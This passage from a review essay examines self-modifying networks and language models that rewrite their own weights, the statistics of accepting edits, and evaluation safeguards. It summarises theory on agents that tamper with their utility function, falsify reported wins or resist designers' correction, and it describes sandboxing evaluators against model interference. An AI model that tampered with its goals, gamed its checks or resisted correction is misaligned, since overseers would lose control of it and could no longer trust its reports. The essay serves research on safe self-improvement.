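The pool sorts networks by performance into 100 compartments, each of which keeps its 100 most recent networks. Every network has three SRWM-like layers, with 32 hidden units. The software adds no noise to the weights. Different versions arise because the networks' actions are partly random and the environment can be random too.

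Without gradient descent, a network needs to be able to change its own weights. If it only had memory, its weights would stay at their random values, whereas gradient descent can find good weights for such a network.

The first task was a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose the lever that gave 1. Hill-climbing did equally well. When the levers swapped at random intervals, the networks learned to follow the swaps, but only if they received the reward as an input.

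On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, self-modification improved the networks faster than hill-climbing with carefully tuned noise. Kirsch and Schmidhuber interpret this as evidence that selection also favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves. But the update rule changes many weights in a coordinated way, which might work better than independent noise even if the networks never got better at modifying themselves. Comparing the changes made by early and late networks from the same starting point would distinguish between the two explanations. The best networks also balanced the pole for only about 100 steps, while Pedersen and colleagues' later hypernetworks reached the maximum of 500 in their version of the task.

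People still chose the architecture, the form of the updates, the reward and the rule for picking networks. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is "a (minimalistic) meta optimizer". The method removes the part of the outer loop that designs changes but keeps the part that selects them.

### Accepting a change after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a stricter way to select changes. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the environment and another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function, which values expected future rewards while taking into account the computation required.

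The machine makes a rewrite when its search finds a proof that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. It also has to account for how the rewrite affects all later rewrites, and in this sense a single proof covers every level of learning to learn.

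The machine can even rewrite its proof searcher. Schmidhuber gives the easy example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine can prove that this change is worth the small effort without calculating the exact utility of making it or not making it.

Most changes to a neural network would be much harder to justify. Fan and colleagues' best self-edit added 0.5 to every time-step bias in 48 layers. To prove that this edit helps, a machine would need axioms about which maths problems it will face, and would then have to derive how 27 billion weights behave over thousands of tokens. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical obstacle is obtaining a model of those problems and a proof. Uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof, because proofs can be about probabilities.

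Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some good rewrites because it can't prove they are good. With limited time, it also misses rewrites whose proofs are too long to find. Even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is good if the axioms describe the world wrongly.

### Accepting a change after a test

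Testing an edit doesn't require a theory of why it works, but an edit can raise the test score by luck. Suppose a model writes four edits, none of which affects its true accuracy. Each edit changes one answer in ten, from right to wrong or from wrong to right with equal probability. On 16 test problems, the standard error of the measured gain is √(0.1 / 16), or about 8 percentage points. If the errors in the four measurements are independent, the best edit will appear to gain about 8 points on average. With 256 problems, this false gain is about 2 points.

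*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions rather than their weights. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and software kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of problems. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. In a follow-up study planned in advance, the final version's score on a reused set of 16 problems was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new problems. With 256 problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

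A lucky score may also block real progress. If a version with a true accuracy of 50% happens to get 10 of 16 problems right, a later version with a true accuracy of 55% will probably score lower on the same problems and be rejected. Hu and Tang did not isolate this as a cause, though their results are consistent with it.

The trouble gets worse when a model sees its results before it writes the next edit. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, explain that later edits then partly depend on the test problems themselves. Standard corrections for making many comparisons assume that they don't. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, tells the model only which edit it accepted, if any. Since even these decisions reveal something, REUSE sets a threshold strict enough for every possible history of decisions:

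allowed error = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the allowed chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of edits accepted so far, and K is the number of edits per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. With α = 5% and K = 8, the allowed error for each comparison is 0.16% in round 1 and about two in a billion in round 10 after two acceptances. An edit that won every problem on which the two versions differed would then need about 30 such problems to be accepted.

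Sun and colleagues had a language model spend 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest. With other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. With REUSE, none were, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. Hu and Tang also found that, over whole runs, more cautious acceptance rules did not beat keeping the version with the best score. So far, such rules have made claims of improvement more trustworthy without making the systems improve faster.

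Wu and colleagues test each candidate on fresh data and divide a fixed total chance of error among the tests. If the total is 5%, the first test might get 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, so that the sum never exceeds 5%. By their formula for one simple test, an edit worth 6.6 points needs about 4,700 fresh problems to have an 80% chance of passing at the 2.5% level, and an edit worth 1 point needs about 203,000. More efficient tests need less data, but small gains still take a lot of data to confirm.

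Fan and colleagues limit the problem by keeping sessions separate, so the result on the reserved problems can't influence later sessions. If the model kept its notes and edits from one session to the next, the reserved problems would gradually become less useful as a check.

### Would a self-modifying agent keep its goals?

A self-modifying agent might change its goal as well as its abilities. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would normally avoid changing its goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self shares it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

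One of their examples is an agent that earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value of 1. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps its goal. If it switches, its future self will play carelessly and earn 0.1. Rewards count for 10% less with each further step, so a constant reward of r is worth 10r in total. The agent's choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

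| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | by its current goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | by its current goal, predicting how its behaviour will change | 6 | 1 | keeps its goal |

The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it doesn't foresee that a modification will change how it acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, after which it still acts optimally according to its original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an earlier result for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. A Gödel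 machine behaves similarly, since it may change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must begin with an optimal policy and know what each modification would do. Its utility function and its beliefs about the environment must not depend on the modifications. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

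Keeping a goal isn't always desirable either. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the goal to develop as the agent learned more, the agent may modify itself to stop learning.

Trained networks don't fit this description well. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learning algorithm can use a single fixed rule to choose its next action from its history of inputs. By the same reasoning, an SRWM follows one policy however much its weights change, since its starting matrix determines how it responds to every sequence of inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these weight changes.

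A language model that overwrites its own weights comes closer, but it has no explicit utility function and may be poor at predicting what an edit will do. The edit that left Fan and colleagues' 9-billion-weight model unable to solve any problems looks more like the ignorant agent's accidental damage than a change of goal. The theorem doesn't show that such a model would preserve the goals its developers intended, or that it would resist correction.

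### What an evaluation covers

An evaluation describes the weights it tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish certifying a particular set of weights from certifying the procedure that produced them. Fan and colleagues' eight checked sessions differed only in their random seeds, yet their results ranged from no edit to a gain of 6.6 points. A good result from one session is therefore weak evidence of how the next edit will turn out.

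If a network loses its changes at every reset, developers can test its starting weights on many sequences and return to those weights later. The longer the network runs without a reset, the further its weights may move from any the developers have tested.

Even a small persistent edit needs a new evaluation. Astra's edit changed 0.016% of a Qwen model's weights but multiplied its maths score by six. The evaluation also has to cover more than the skill the edit was meant to improve, because a maths test won't detect a change in how the model responds to dangerous requests.

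Such an evaluation is only useful if the model can't interfere with it. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that accepted changes may not rewrite. Any change to this layer needs a separate justification. In Fan and colleagues' repair experiment, the model had instructions to work from the damaged copy. Its code could have opened the undamaged weights on the same disk but never did. In the second protocol, the software confined the model to its own working folder.

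### Weight editing and recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement is recursive when an improved system makes the next improvement and gets better at improving itself. Fan and colleagues believe self-rewriting is "a necessary step" towards this. They imagine a deployed model that keeps repairing its weaknesses between tasks, without a training pipeline.

Ren and colleagues describe a wider range of ways for an agent to improve. These include changes to its weights and changes to its scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. They regard weight changes as slower but more stable, and scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to undo. In their view, earlier work on self-improvement struggled because systems had to search through raw weights or low-level code, whereas language models can search among changes expressed in words. Self-rewriting combines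 these two kinds of search, since the model reasons in words and code about which weights to change. But it seems unnecessary when an agent has so many other ways to improve.

Direct evidence of recursion is also missing. Fan and colleagues leave running a session with the edited model to future work. In Ling and colleagues' system, letting the edits change the editor brought no clear benefit.

Ren and colleagues see reliable evaluation as a long-standing weakness of self-improving systems. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. Fan and colleagues propose that every model produced by self-rewriting be evaluated for safety as well as task performance, and that a person approve it before anyone uses it.
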